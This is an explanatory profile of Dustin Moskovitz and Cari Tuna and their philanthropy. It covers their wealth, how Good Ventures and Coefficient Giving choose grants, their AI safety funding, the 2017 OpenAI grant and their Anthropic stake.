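# Dustin Moskovitz and Cari Tuna: the donors behind Open Philanthropy, their money and their views on AI

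## Where the money comes from and how it became a foundation

Dustin Moskovitz and Cari Tuna are an American couple who are giving away a fortune that began with Facebook. Moskovitz co-founded Facebook in 2004 and the office-software company Asana in 2008. Tuna reported for the Wall Street Journal until 2011, when she left to work on philanthropy full time. They give mostly through a foundation, Good Ventures, which has no full-time staff and takes advice from a separate grantmaker, Open Philanthropy, which changed its name to Coefficient Giving in November 2025. The money goes to global health, farm animal welfare, scientific research, pandemic preparedness and several other causes.

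One of those causes is AI safety, which is research and policy work meant to keep advanced AI systems from causing serious harm. Open Philanthropy began funding it in 2015, seven years before ChatGPT was released. *One of Anthropic's Biggest I.P.O. Winners Feels a Bit Uneasy* (Jacobine, 2026) reproduces a New York Times report that describes Moskovitz as the biggest funder of AI safety nonprofits. The report also describes him as deeply involved in effective altruism, a movement that uses evidence and reasoning to decide how to do the most good.

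### The fortune

Moskovitz was studying economics at Harvard when he, Mark Zuckerberg and a few others started Facebook. He left Harvard after two years to work on the site in Palo Alto, California, first as chief technology officer and later as vice president of engineering. In October 2008 he announced that he was leaving Facebook to start Asana with Justin Rosenstein, an engineering manager there. He kept his Facebook shares, which made him rich. In March 2011 Forbes put his stake at 2.34% of the company and named him the world's youngest self-made billionaire.

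Forbes put Moskovitz's net worth at $9.6 billion in December 2016, when he was 32 (Covello, 2016, *What America's Second Richest Entrepreneur Under 40 Wants You to Know*). Facebook was then worth about $340 billion. If he still held about the same share of the company as in 2011, 2.34%, his stock was worth roughly $8 billion and made up most of his wealth.

Moskovitz made a second, smaller fortune from Asana, which sells software for tracking projects and tasks. It went public in September 2020 at a value of about $5.5 billion, through a direct listing, in which existing shares start trading without the company selling new ones. Moskovitz was its chief executive for most of its history. In March 2025 he announced that he would step down, and the share price fell by about a quarter, reducing the value of his own stake of around 53%. He handed over in mid-2025 and stayed on as chair.

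Forbes estimated Moskovitz's net worth at $10.2 billion as of April 2026. That is barely more than in 2016, even though shares of Facebook's parent company, Meta, rose several times over in between, probably because he sold or gave away a good part of his holding, much of it to the foundation.

Any such number is an outsider's estimate that changes with two share prices. It covers only what Moskovitz personally owns, which is a good deal less than the money the couple can direct. It excludes the assets of Good Ventures, which are no longer his, and the couple's shares in the AI company Anthropic, which they moved into a nonprofit in early 2025 so that they would not profit personally from a sale.

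Published figures for the foundation's own assets differ, but a fair estimate is between $8 billion and $10 billion. Grantable, a website that compiles tax filings, lists total assets of $7.9 billion for 2024. Granted AI, a similar site, shows assets growing from $27 million in 2012 to $5.9 billion in 2023, but also lists an undated "current" total of $10.1 billion. The larger figure may come from a later filing, or from valuing the assets at market prices instead of at cost.

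This probably explains why Forbes and Fortune both ran headlines in November 2025 about the couple giving away $20 billion, about twice the estimate of Moskovitz's personal net worth. Adding the foundation's assets to his own gives $18 billion or $20 billion, depending on which total one uses. The Anthropic shares may or may not be included. Outsiders can't easily check, because the couple's spokesman would not name the nonprofit that received them.

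### The pledge, and who does the work

Moskovitz and Tuna signed the Giving Pledge in December 2010, before they had a foundation or much idea of what to fund. Cha (2014), in *Cari Tuna and Dustin Moskovitz*, describes it as a campaign Bill Gates and Warren Buffett started to encourage billionaires to donate most of their wealth. Signers publicly promise to give away more than half, during their lives or in their wills. Tuna was 25, and according to *Cari Tuna*, a profile on the grantmaker Coefficient Giving's website, she is the youngest person ever to sign.

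Signing the Pledge in 2010 is weak evidence of what a donor will do. The Pledge isn't a contract, so no court can enforce it, and it sets no timetable and specifies no causes. A signer can meet it by transferring money to his own foundation, where the money may sit for decades. In the announcement of its new name, Coefficient Giving (2025) wrote that three in four of the richest billionaires in the United States have so far given away less than 5% of their fortunes, and that many who have declared charitable intentions are behind on them. Coefficient Giving wants those billionaires as partners, so it has a reason to stress how little they give.

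The couple have since promised more than the Pledge requires. Coefficient Giving describes them as committed to spending down "the vast majority of their wealth within their lifetimes". That rules out stopping at half or leaving the giving to a will, both of which the Pledge allows. It also rules out the usual design of a large American foundation, which spends a small share of its assets each year and lasts indefinitely. In *Our Story*, a letter on the Good Ventures website, Moskovitz and Tuna write that they will carry on "until we've moved the last dollar out the door". This promise is no more enforceable than the Pledge, but it is easier to hold them to because it has a rough deadline, the end of their lives.

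According to the letter, Tuna took the lead at Good Ventures, which was to do the spending, while Moskovitz was busy running Asana. She treated the job like a reporting assignment, reading up on the history of philanthropy and interviewing hundreds of people in health, science, education and other fields. Most of them told the couple to follow their passions. Moskovitz and Tuna write that this advice didn't help much, because they cared most about having the biggest impact they could and were open to any cause.

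The division of labour has lasted, and Tuna is still formally in charge of the giving. She chairs both Good Ventures and Coefficient Giving, and sits on the board of GiveWell, the charity evaluator from which Coefficient Giving grew. Moskovitz has a smaller formal role. Open Philanthropy's *Dustin Moskovitz*, a team page from his time as Asana's chief executive, lists him as a co-founder of Good Ventures and, with Tuna, as one of the grantmaker's main funders. He has been more public than Tuna on AI.

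### Good Ventures takes shape

The couple built Good Ventures in stages, so sources reasonably date its founding to either 2011 or 2012. Inside Philanthropy's *Dustin Moskovitz and Cari Tuna* describes the 2011 version as a public charity that they created with the Silicon Valley Community Foundation, which manages charitable funds for local donors. In 2012, with the community foundation's guidance, they set up two organizations of their own, the Good Ventures Foundation and a company called Good Ventures LLC. The tax authorities issued their ruling on the Good Ventures Foundation in 2013.

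The foundation is legally a private foundation, which brings tax advantages but requires it to disclose its grants in a yearly tax return and bars it from supporting candidates for office. The LLC is a for-profit investment firm that donates its earnings to the foundation. It can put money into businesses as freely as any investor. Other technology donors have set up similar pairs, and critics of the arrangement generally object to the LLC because it has to disclose far less than a foundation does.

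The foundation is banned from backing candidates, so the couple's political donations can't have come from it. Moskovitz is one of the largest donors to the Democratic Party. He and Tuna gave $20 million to Hillary Clinton's side in 2016, and he gave $24 million in support of Joe Biden in 2020.

### From GiveWell's spare project to Coefficient Giving

Moskovitz and Tuna trace Coefficient Giving back to a conversation with Holden Karnofsky, a co-founder of GiveWell, which they call a turning point. Karnofsky told them that iodine deficiency is a leading cause of intellectual disability worldwide and that adding iodine to table salt easily prevents it. They had always eaten iodised salt without thinking about it, and they wondered how many other problems like this there were.

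Tuna joined GiveWell's board in April 2011. GiveWell was then known for short lists of charities backed by strong evidence, which suited people giving a few hundred dollars. Moskovitz and Tuna, who had billions, could also consider options outside those lists, such as policy work or research that might fail. In September 2011 GiveWell started GiveWell Labs to look into this broader kind of giving, and in June 2012 it announced a close partnership with Good Ventures. GiveWell Labs changed its name to the Open Philanthropy Project in August 2014.

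For three more years it had no separate legal existence. GiveWell (2017) says that Open Philanthropy became independent in June 2017, and that the two organisations have had separate money, staff and governing bodies since then. But Tuna is on both boards, and Good Ventures and Coefficient Giving have helped pay GiveWell's operating costs, up to a cap of 20%.

Open Philanthropy also stayed legally separate from Good Ventures, even though nearly all the money it advised on was the couple's. Donors of this size more often hire staff into the foundation itself. Coefficient Giving says it stayed separate because it always meant to work for other donors once it had the capacity to handle the couple's grants. The two are not fully independent, however, because the same person chairs both the foundation that gives the money and the organisation that advises on where it goes.

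InfluenceWatch, a conservative site that tracks advocacy groups and their funders and is hostile to the couple's politics, reports that Tuna formed another entity, a nonprofit called Open Philanthropy Advisors, at the end of 2024. Coefficient Giving did not mention it in its announcement the following year. It may be only a reorganisation on paper.

Open Philanthropy renamed itself Coefficient Giving on 18 November 2025. It chose the word because a coefficient multiplies whatever is next to it, and the organisation wants to multiply other people's giving through its research and advice. With the change, its programme areas became funds that outside donors can pay into. It also offers these donors tailored lists of grants and practical help, such as with choosing a legal vehicle. It invites approaches from anyone looking to give more than $250,000 a year, and The Chronicle of Philanthropy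 reported that it would not charge for the advice.

Coefficient Giving was already directing money from donors other than Good Ventures: over $100 million in 2024, and more than twice that in the first ten and a half months of 2025. The largest effort was a fund against lead poisoning, to which twelve partners committed over $125 million. The 2024 and 2025 figures are consistent with the Chronicle's total of more than $300 million over two years, most of which went to global health.

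But the $300 million from outside donors was only about 7% of all the money that Coefficient Giving had helped to direct by then. Most of it went to health, so outside donors had even less effect on who pays for the AI work. The new name reflected an ambition to draw on more donors, but as of late 2025 most of the money had come from the couple.

### How much they have given, and how much is left

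In November 2025, Coefficient Giving said it had helped the couple give over $4 billion. The letter on the Good Ventures site puts their giving at more than $5 billion. By its own account, the letter was written fourteen years after Good Ventures was founded, or around 2025, so timing alone may not explain a gap of up to a billion dollars. The organisations don't reconcile the two figures, but the larger one may include grants made without Coefficient Giving's help.

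The foundation's tax filings are a poor check on either total. Granted AI counts 887 grants worth $812.7 million, but that sum exactly matches three years of giving ($150 million in 2020, $341.8 million in 2022 and $320.9 million in 2023), so it is not a lifetime figure. Even so, a foundation that started from almost nothing in 2012 and paid out about $340 million in a strong year would have struggled to reach $5 billion by 2025. Some of the couple's giving must have gone through other channels, so adding up the foundation's published grants will undercount it.

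Coefficient Giving also says, based on Forbes data, that Moskovitz and Tuna have given away a greater portion of their wealth than any other major living philanthropists of their age. They were 41 and 40 at the time, and there are few major philanthropists in their early forties. If they have given $5 billion and Moskovitz still has $10.2 billion, they have given away about a third of their wealth. If the foundation's $7.9 billion also counts as theirs, the share falls to a little over a fifth. Both shares are high for American billionaires but some way short of the half that the Giving Pledge asks for.

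The promise to spend nearly everything within their lifetimes is even more demanding, but in 2024 the foundation took in about four times what it spent. Grantable lists revenue of $1.51 billion and expenses of $377 million. If the couple and the foundation together hold $18 billion, spending it over forty years would require giving $450 million a year with no investment returns, or a little over $1 billion a year with returns of 5% after inflation. Their giving since 2011 has averaged about $360 million a year, even using the larger total.

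## How the donors decide which causes are funded

Moskovitz and Tuna let Coefficient Giving choose most of the grants, because Good Ventures has no staff to do it and giving away $1 billion a year takes more decisions than two people can make. They still make the larger decisions themselves, such as how fast to spend and which causes to start or stop funding.

### The path of a grant

Most grants begin with Coefficient Giving's programme staff, who look for people and projects worth funding in their field. Others begin with an open call for proposals. The staff investigate the applicant and submit the grant for internal review. If it passes, Coefficient Giving recommends it to Good Ventures, which approves and pays for it.

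In September 2025, Open Philanthropy recommended $28.7 million over three years for FAR.AI, a nonprofit that works to make advanced AI systems more trustworthy. According to Longterm Wiki's *FAR.AI — AI Safety Research and Field-building*, which copies the entry from the grants database, the money was for a larger research team, an internship and fellowship programme, and a governance team. Grant review has become lighter in places as the sums have grown. Alexander Berger, the chief executive, writes in Coefficient Giving's *2025 Letter from the CEO* (2026) that the technical AI safety team changed its approval process in 2025 to move faster, and made more than 200 grants that year.

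The couple also hold two of the five seats on the board of Coefficient Giving, the organisation that advises them, and Tuna is the chair. The board decides on some of the largest sums. GiveWell reports that on 8 December 2025 the board approved $175 million for Coefficient Giving to set aside in 2026 for the charities GiveWell recommends. Coefficient Giving, in partnership with Good Ventures, has since increased the amount to $1 billion.

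Moskovitz and Tuna hold two of the five votes on Open Philanthropy's board, which is not a majority. Moskovitz has argued on the Effective Altruism Forum, a discussion site, that his "apparent power" comes from the lack of other funders, "not from structural control", and has said he would be happy to leave the board. His leaving would change little, because if Good Ventures won't pay for a grant, the staff still have to find another donor or drop it.

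In *Philanthropy at an Inflection Point*, a 2026 interview with Stanford PACS, Stanford University's centre on philanthropy, Tuna says they invest heavily in grantmakers with deep expertise and trust their judgement because they are closest to the work. She expects many grants to fail and accepts this for the sake of a few very large successes. Some of their science grants stalled, while others helped David Baker, who later won a Nobel Prize, to design proteins with AI. She also regrets being too careful. Her staff identified lead poisoning as a possible cause to fund in 2019, but they were slow to act on it, partly because they decided to wait for more data.

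### The test for a cause

Open Philanthropy chose its causes by three criteria. Importance is how many individuals a problem affects, and how deeply. Neglectedness is how little attention and money it gets from others, especially large philanthropists. Tractability is the chance that a philanthropic funder can help make significant progress. If a cause looked promising, researchers read the literature, interviewed experts and checked whether there were enough good projects to fund. Tuna says the criteria must be considered together, since a problem may be neglected because nobody can make progress on it.

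AI risk did very well on importance. Coefficient Giving thinks rapid progress in AI could plausibly lead to the extinction or permanent disempowerment of humanity. Even a small chance of that would make AI risk one of the most important problems there is. It also did well on neglectedness. *An overview of the AI safety funding situation*, a post on the Effective Altruism Forum, cites an estimate that total spending on AI safety was only about $9 million in 2017, two years after Open Philanthropy had started.

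Tractability was the weak point. Berger writes that the early funding "felt highly speculative", and that the field lacked both talent and a clear idea of what to do. Open Philanthropy responded by funding training programmes and new research centres, and leaving them free to try different approaches. One of the first grants, in August 2015, was $1.2 million to the Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit concerned with risks from powerful technologies (Longterm Wiki, *Future of Life Institute — Artificial Intelligence Risk Reduction*).

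Berger's favourite example is a summer programme that people at a Stanford student group started as a side project. Open Philanthropy gave it $250,000 in 2019, and its first cohort had five fellows. The programme, now called MATS, trains several cohorts of around 100 people a year and reports that over 80% of its alumni work full time in AI safety and security. This suggests that money could create some of the talent the field was missing, but Berger picked the example with hindsight, so it is weak evidence of how the average early grant turned out.

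Open Philanthropy began systematically checking the beliefs behind its AI work only in about 2019. Carlsmith (2025), in *Leaving Open Philanthropy, going to Anthropic*, recalls joining a new research team that year to investigate four hypotheses: that advanced AI would come soon, that it would then improve quickly, that it would transform the economy, and that it could be catastrophic. The team published long reports on each. Carlsmith says the aim was to let readers who didn't trust the staff follow the argument and point out where it went wrong. A sceptic could object that the organisation was by then looking for reasons to support a choice it had already made.

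Tuna and Berger both took longer than their colleagues to be convinced of the case for AI safety work. Tuna told Stanford PACS that for most of her time in philanthropy her heart was in global health, and that she "didn't fully feel the urgency" of AI safety as her colleagues did. She changed her mind because she saw AI progress speed up year after year and trusted the people closest to it. Berger, who spent most of his time at the organisation on health and US policy, writes that he doubted AI work was as important or tractable as his colleagues thought. For years, then, Tuna helped pay for a cause she found less compelling than her staff did, which is good evidence that she defers to them.

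### How much goes to AI safety

AI safety was a fairly small part of the giving for most of the first decade. Secondary sources often put it at $336 million, or 12% of the total. Both figures come from the same forum post as the 2017 estimate. They are based on about $2.8 billion in grants up to about 2023, so they are a poor guide to current giving.

The organisation's own figures are much higher. Coefficient Giving's *We're Urgently Scaling Our Work on AI and Biosecurity* (September 2026) reports that the organisation committed $168 million to technical AI safety, security and fieldbuilding in 2024. Manifund's *AI Safety Funder Bulletin* (2026), a running survey of funders by a site for charitable projects, puts the 2025 figure at $351 million. Coefficient Giving directed roughly $650 million to all causes in 2024 and over $1 billion in 2025, so the AI share rose from about a quarter to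 about a third. Technical research grew fastest, from $46 million to $157 million.

Coefficient Giving's public grants database is incomplete, so adding up the grants in it gives too low a total. Manifund found $324.3 million there for the whole AI fund in 2025, which is less than Coefficient Giving says it committed to only part of its AI work. Some of the largest recent grants are also missing, including a $160 million grant to an organisation called Resolution, which Coefficient Giving announced in July 2026.

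Coefficient Giving has allocated $1 billion for 2026 to catastrophic risks, which include pandemics as well as AI. Funding for global health has also grown. The $1 billion for GiveWell's charities in 2026 compares with the $87 million that Open Philanthropy's *Our Progress in 2024 and Plans for 2025* gives for 2024. Both budgets can grow at once because the couple are trying to spend faster.

### The areas Good Ventures dropped in 2024

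The clearest case of the donors overruling their advisers came in June 2024, when Good Ventures announced that it would leave "a handful of sub-causes" and, by default, stop expanding into new causes in the near term. The cuts came to less than 5% of its yearly grantmaking, probably under $30 million, and less than 10% of any one focus area. Good Ventures wrote that it had expanded too fast for its leaders to engage properly with each area. It said that the decision was its own, not the staff's, and did not reflect the value of the grantees' work.

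It did not say which areas. In his forum post sharing the news, *An update from Good Ventures*, Berger (2024) named only digital minds, a new area his staff had wanted to explore. This is research on whether AI systems could have interests that matter morally. A commenter added wild animal welfare, the welfare of invertebrates such as farmed shrimp, and gene editing, but there has never been an official list. The overall budget for farm animals stayed the same.

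The cuts also affected parts of the rationalist community, which grew up around the website LessWrong and is interested in reasoning and AI risk. Oliver Habryka heads Lightcone Infrastructure, the nonprofit that runs LessWrong. He wrote that Open Philanthropy could apparently no longer fund Lightcone, even though the nonprofit works on AI safety. He called the new policy a blacklist of methods, associations and conclusions.

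Moskovitz spent hours answering questions under Berger's post. He asked readers to quote him rather than paraphrase, because many of them had reduced his reasons to a fear of bad publicity. His main point was that every area takes more from him than money: "energy, attention, stress, political influence. Those are more finite than capital." He was willing to accept that for causes he believed in. But he had thought about insect welfare for a long time without being convinced that it was a better use of money than helping chickens, cows or pigs. He wrote that he had "deferred for a really long time, until it became too much," and he preferred to let someone who felt strongly about insect welfare take over.

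He also felt responsible for what grantees did with the money. He objected to the rationalist habit of judging people's ideas separately from their other opinions, which he thought made room for people with fringe views. He was tired of finding someone he loathed on a platform, "only to discover I paid for the platform". His doubts extended beyond the areas themselves to the advice he was getting. "Empirically, I don't sufficiently trust OPs judgement either," he wrote of Open Philanthropy.

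That is hard to reconcile with Tuna's account of trusting the people with the deepest understanding. She and Moskovitz may disagree, or they may trust those people less when a grant could embarrass the donors. Reputation was certainly a factor. Moskovitz at first agreed with Habryka that it mattered, and explained that work on digital minds could make people think AI safety was about "Terminator scenarios". He later withdrew the comment because he thought readers had misunderstood what he was agreeing with. He said his moral concern did include digital minds, but that another funder could take on the work with fewer drawbacks.

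Several commenters doubted that the cuts would protect anyone's reputation. One pointed out that most of the bad press about effective altruism had been about AI risk and FTX, the failed cryptocurrency exchange whose founder was a major donor to the movement. Good Ventures was continuing to fund AI work. Moskovitz replied that he came from the "less is less" school of publicity. Another commenter argued that some of the best work for animals, such as stunning shrimp before slaughter, got funding only because donors had once been willing to consider strange ideas.

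Habryka complained specifically about how Open Philanthropy handled his request to fund Lightspeed Grants, a programme he was building to help other donors give money away. He said staff turned him down after six months of delays, without asking how much he needed, and had discouraged this kind of work for years. Moskovitz said he was sorry to hear it and took much of the blame for the time lost. He also accepted, based on Habryka's description of how staff and grantees felt, that there was "a chilling effect from my decisions".

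Berger apologised to the grantees for the surprise. He acknowledged that his staff would face more constraints and agreed with Habryka that they would lose a "non-trivial" part of their most valuable grants. He considered it a judgement call whether the change was "huge", as Habryka thought.

### Who replaced the money

On 1 October 2025 an update to Berger's post announced that Good Ventures was again open to funding work on digital minds. It would also consider a wider range of right-of-centre AI policy work, and a few smaller areas such as research on humanity's long-run future, case by case. In the meantime Longview, which advises large donors, had helped start the field of digital sentience. Macroscopic, a Swiss nonprofit, also funds work on AI welfare. What happened to the animal projects is less clear, because nobody has published how much funding each one lost.

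Moskovitz has since put money into two grant programmes that Coefficient Giving doesn't run. Manifund reports that he is providing $29 million of the roughly $63 million in the main 2026 round of the Survival and Flourishing Fund, which until then had a single donor, the Skype co-founder Jaan Tallinn. He is also backing Lightcone Commons, a system for several donors to use together. Habryka, his most persistent critic, built it and launched it in July 2026, two years after their argument. According to the launch post, Moskovitz's share was about $5 million for the first round, and would be $10 million over the first year if it went well. Outside evaluators recommend the grants in both programmes, so they may need less of his attention, which he had said was scarce.

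### A field with one main funder

Berger himself called the reliance on Good Ventures "a structural risk", especially for work on catastrophic risks. If one couple pays for most of a field, researchers have a reason to choose topics the couple will like, and a change of mind can close an area overnight. Manifund's estimates give a sense of the scale:

| Funder | AI safety giving, 2025 | Expected, 2026 |
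|---|---|---|
| Coefficient Giving | $409 million | $1 billion |
| OpenAI Foundation | none | $250 million |
| Longview Philanthropy | $60 million | $200 million |
| Macroscopic | $30 million | $100 million |
| Astralis Foundation | not given | $100 million |
| Survival and Flourishing Fund | $35 million | $64 million |
| Seven smaller funders together | about $32 million | about $138 million |

On these numbers, Coefficient Giving's share falls from nearly three-quarters to a little over half. The numbers are rough because the $1 billion includes biosecurity, some money is counted twice, and the Survival and Flourishing Fund's total includes Moskovitz's own gifts. A single grantee can also depend on one funder more than it appears to. *FAR.AI Secures Over $30 Million in Multi-Funder Support* lists five principal supporters for 2025, but a single $28.7 million grant from Open Philanthropy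 was probably about nine-tenths of the total.

Defenders of the couple answer that it is their money. One commenter under Berger's post thought it healthier for projects to have donors who wholeheartedly believe in them, and expected the best of the dropped projects to find such donors. After Moskovitz left the forum, MacAskill praised Good Ventures in a post in *William MacAskill's Shortform*. Few critics disputed that the couple could spend as they liked. The critics worried about what happens to a field with only one funder, and Moskovitz largely shared that worry. He wrote that being the sole funder got in the way of finding others, and that he had become fixated on the problem after FTX collapsed.

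Coefficient Giving's main remedy is to run funds that other donors can join. One is the fund for lead poisoning. Another is the Abundance and Growth Fund, which has $120 million over three years for housing, science and economic growth, and whose donors include Patrick Collison of the payments company Stripe. Donors other than the couple provided about a fifth of the money Coefficient Giving directed in 2025, but most of their money has gone to global health, not AI safety.

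Habryka doubted that such funds could make the advice independent. He thought staff would keep protecting Moskovitz's reputation even when advising other donors, so a large new donor should hire some of them away and start a separate organisation. Moskovitz thought more donors would reduce his influence, and said he didn't get in the way of existing ones. Habryka's worry looks reasonable, at least on digital minds. Berger asked publicly for other funders in 2024, and Longview did some of the work. But in October 2025, after Good Ventures had changed its mind, Open Philanthropy was still working out where to fit the subject into its own programmes.

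## From a grant to OpenAI to a stake in Anthropic

Most of the couple's AI money goes to nonprofits. But they have twice backed a frontier lab, a company that builds the most capable AI models, in the hope of making it more careful. In 2017 Open Philanthropy gave OpenAI a grant and got a seat on its board. In 2021 Moskovitz and Tuna put their own money into Anthropic, a new company whose founders had recently left OpenAI.

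### The grant to OpenAI

Open Philanthropy granted OpenAI $30 million over three years. It published its reasons in March 2017 (Open Philanthropy, 2017), when OpenAI was still a nonprofit research group less than two years old. The grant was 25 times what Open Philanthropy had given the Future of Life Institute in 2015, and OpenAI could spend it on anything.

OpenAI had asked about money for safety research. Open Philanthropy responded by proposing a partnership in which its executive director, Holden Karnofsky, would join OpenAI's board and, with one other director, oversee the safety and governance work. He planned to visit about once a week and expected to push for research on alignment (getting AI systems to pursue the goals people intend) and for more analysis of future policy problems.

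Open Philanthropy was open about wanting influence, writing that "the case for this grant hinges on the benefits we anticipate from our partnership". It expected the few companies doing the most advanced research to shape the whole field, because safety researchers would need to work with them and policymakers would listen to them. It thought OpenAI and DeepMind fitted that description best. It also thought that if AI transformed society within 20 years, OpenAI would probably matter far more than any group that worked only on reducing risk. Open Philanthropy doubted its ability to plan ten years ahead, so it preferred a close relationship with an important lab to funding one line of research.

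Open Philanthropy was right about OpenAI's importance, but this didn't settle whether one or two directors could steer the organisation. There were already signs of disagreement. OpenAI had at first stressed distributing AI broadly, while Open Philanthropy thought some breakthroughs might have to be kept secure. By 2017 Open Philanthropy knew of no clear disagreements, but wrote that it wouldn't be surprised by new ones.

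The two organisations also had close personal ties. Dario Amodei and Paul Christiano, both researchers at OpenAI, were technical advisers to Open Philanthropy and lived in the same house as Karnofsky. Karnofsky was engaged to Amodei's sister Daniela. Open Philanthropy disclosed all this in its announcement, which OpenAI staff reviewed before publication. It also wrote that it had picked out OpenAI and DeepMind largely on the views of its technical advisers, but did not say whether Amodei and Christiano had advised on the choice.

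### What the board seat achieved

Karnofsky sat on OpenAI's board from 2017 to 2021. Open Philanthropy had planned to judge the partnership partly by whether it led to "concrete differences in OpenAI's activities", but board discussions are confidential and little about his influence is public. One defender of the grant, who had discussed it with Karnofsky, said Karnofsky had encouraged the other leaders to spend time on safety and governance, but conceded that it is hard to show what any single director changed.

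Critics of the grant worry less about the seat than about the money, which they think may have sped up AI development. Defenders argue that OpenAI would have existed anyway. Its other backers had pledged up to $1 billion. OpenAI turned to investors in 2019, and without the grant it would probably have done so somewhat sooner. Critics reply that this kind of research is unpredictable, so extra money buys more attempts at a breakthrough before the next fundraising round.

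Open Philanthropy's $30 million was a larger share of OpenAI's funding than the pledges suggest. OpenAI later said that it had received less than $45 million from Elon Musk and more than $90 million from other donors, so Open Philanthropy may have provided over a fifth of its donations. The grant probably didn't decide whether OpenAI survived, but it could well have affected how long OpenAI remained a pure nonprofit.

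OpenAI created a for-profit arm in 2019 to raise money from investors. According to the New York Times report that Jacobine reproduces, Moskovitz fell out with OpenAI's leaders as it became more of a business. The Amodeis left, and in 2021 they founded Anthropic with five former colleagues. Former employees told Nolan (*Inside Anthropic's culture clash*, 2026) that the group thought OpenAI's leaders did not take safety seriously enough. Some also mentioned personal conflicts between Dario Amodei and Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive.

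Karnofsky, by then married to Daniela Amodei, gave up his seat because she was helping to start a competitor. Personal ties had made the partnership easy to set up, and now they helped to end it. Helen Toner, a former Open Philanthropy researcher, joined the board later in 2021. In November 2023 she and three other directors dismissed Altman. He was back within five days, and she then left the board. Some people in the AI safety community consider losing that place on the board a worse mistake than the grant itself.

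### Buying into Anthropic

Moskovitz invested in Anthropic's first large funding round, the Series A of May 2021, which Jaan Tallinn led. The round raised $124 million and valued the company at $550 million before the new money. Anthropic was very different from OpenAI in 2017, because its founders had started the company because of safety and Open Philanthropy already knew several of them well. This time the couple also bought shares, whereas the OpenAI grant had given Good Ventures no claim on OpenAI's later value.

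Neither Moskovitz nor Anthropic has published how much he invested. Longterm Wiki estimates $20 million to $50 million across the seed round and the Series A, but doesn't explain the estimate.

Moskovitz also served as a board observer, so he could attend the company's board meetings and argue about decisions but had no vote. That gave him less formal power than Karnofsky had at OpenAI. His comments in those meetings aren't public either.

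The shares give their owner hardly any control. According to Anthropic's *Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026), the filing for its initial public offering (IPO), an entity owned by the seven co-founders has 50.1% of the votes on most matters that go to shareholders. The Long-Term Benefit Trust, whose trustees are supposed to have no financial interest in the company, chooses a majority of the board. An ordinary investor with about 1% of the shares can't outvote the co-founders or the Trust.

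Moskovitz doesn't sound satisfied with the result. In his statement for the IPO, he said the couple had invested "to promote safety, not racing", and that Anthropic and its competitors should slow down. Nobody can check it, but the company might have been less careful without the early money and advice.

### The transfer to a nonprofit

The couple's spokesman, Mike Levine, told the New York Times that they gave up the Anthropic stake in early 2025 to avoid profiting from it. He would not name the nonprofit that received it.

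Coacci (2025), in *Meet the millennial Meta cofounder and ex-journalist wife*, valued the stake at $500 million and said it went to a "nonprofit vehicle" that would reinvest the returns. Her article, published on 10 November 2025, did not date the transfer. Longterm Wiki dates it to November, which may only be the month of the press coverage. Early 2025 is better supported because that date comes from the couple's spokesman.

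Some accounts name the Good Ventures Foundation as the recipient. It is the obvious candidate, but its finances don't confirm this. The returns in ProPublica's *Good Ventures Foundation* run only to June 2024, before the transfer. Kindora's *Good Ventures Foundation*, which summarises a later return, puts the assets at $10.1 billion, up from $7.9 billion in June 2024. The rise is large enough to include a $500 million gift, but it could have several other explanations. Even without the Anthropic transfer, the foundation received $1.9 billion in contributions in the year to June 2023.

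Anthropic's prospectus does not have to identify the holder either. American rules require a company going public to list the holdings of its directors, its top executives, anyone with more than 5% of a class of voting shares, and shareholders who are selling in the offering. A nonprofit that held around 1% and sold nothing could be left out.

Tax rules suggest that the recipient might be a different nonprofit. Donors who give private-company shares to a private foundation can usually deduct only what they paid for them, while those who give to a public charity can deduct the full market value. The difference would be very large for shares that had risen as much as Anthropic's. The couple also keep some of their charitable money in donor-advised funds, which are accounts at a public charity whose donors recommend the grants. These funds don't have to publish each donor's holdings, so a stake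 held in one would be hard to trace. None of this shows that the couple used one for their Anthropic stake.

### What the stake may be worth

Anthropic's shares began trading on 19 November 2026. The company raised a record $81.3 billion in the IPO and another $26 billion in a private sale, according to NPR's *Anthropic says it will put humanity first. Will its IPO change that?* (2026). It was worth $1.5 trillion at its debut, according to Pollard's *Anthropic's record IPO raises hopes for a charitable windfall* (2026).

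The couple's part of that can only be estimated. If their whole stake was worth $500 million in March 2025, when investors valued Anthropic at $61.5 billion, they owned 500 ÷ 61,500, or about 0.81%, of the company. The newsletter article *the 2tn moral machine* lists Anthropic's later private valuations, and the table applies the same percentage to them and to the early stock market values.

| When | Value of Anthropic | 0.81% of it |
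|---|---|---|
| March 2025 | $61.5 billion | $0.5 billion |
| September 2025 | $183 billion | $1.5 billion |
| February 2026 | $380 billion | $3.1 billion |
| May 2026 | $965 billion | $7.8 billion |
| IPO price, $83 a share | $1.5 trillion | $12.2 billion |
| Close on 19 November 2026 | $1.76 trillion | $14.3 billion |
| Close on 20 November 2026, $88.91 a share | about $1.6 trillion | $13.1 billion |

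The last share price comes from *Anthropic After the IPO* (Zinner, 2026). Eight days later, Nolan wrote that the company's value had slipped closer to $1 trillion. At $1 trillion, the same 0.81% stake would be worth $8.1 billion.

These figures are too high because they ignore dilution. Whenever Anthropic issues new shares, each existing holder owns a smaller percentage of the company. Zinner reports that Anthropic expected to keep about $117 billion from the IPO and the private sale, which is nearly 8% of its value at the IPO price. The two funding rounds before that raised $95 billion and would have reduced older holdings by at least another tenth. Those sales alone reduce the $13.1 billion figure to about $11 billion.

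More dilution may follow because Amazon, which owns 14.7% of Anthropic, also holds loans it can exchange for shares, according to Technopolis News' *Amazon and Google to hold nearly 30% of Anthropic after IPO* (2026). Exchanging all of them would raise Amazon's stake to 23.8% and cut every other shareholder's by roughly a tenth.

The date of the $500 million valuation matters even more. If someone calculated that figure in November 2025, using the $183 billion company valuation from September, the stake was only 0.27% of Anthropic. It would have been worth about $4.4 billion at the 20 November price, before dilution.

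The $500 million may also have been only part of the holding. Longterm Wiki treats it that way and puts the whole at 0.8% to 2.5% of Anthropic. The top of that range would be worth $40 billion, but the wiki is weak evidence for such a claim because it values the company at $595 billion in March 2026, which doesn't match the private valuations in the table. Little can be said with confidence beyond what the New York Times wrote, which is that the couple had transferred "their Anthropic stake", suggesting all of it, and that it would be worth billions.

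### The conflict of interest

The transfer stops Moskovitz and Tuna from getting richer when Anthropic's shares rise, but the nonprofit that now owns the shares will have more to give away if Anthropic does well. On the estimates above, a 10% fall in the share price would cost the nonprofit around $1 billion, about as much as Coefficient Giving directed to all causes in 2025. If the couple guide the nonprofit's giving, their philanthropy still has a large financial interest in Anthropic.

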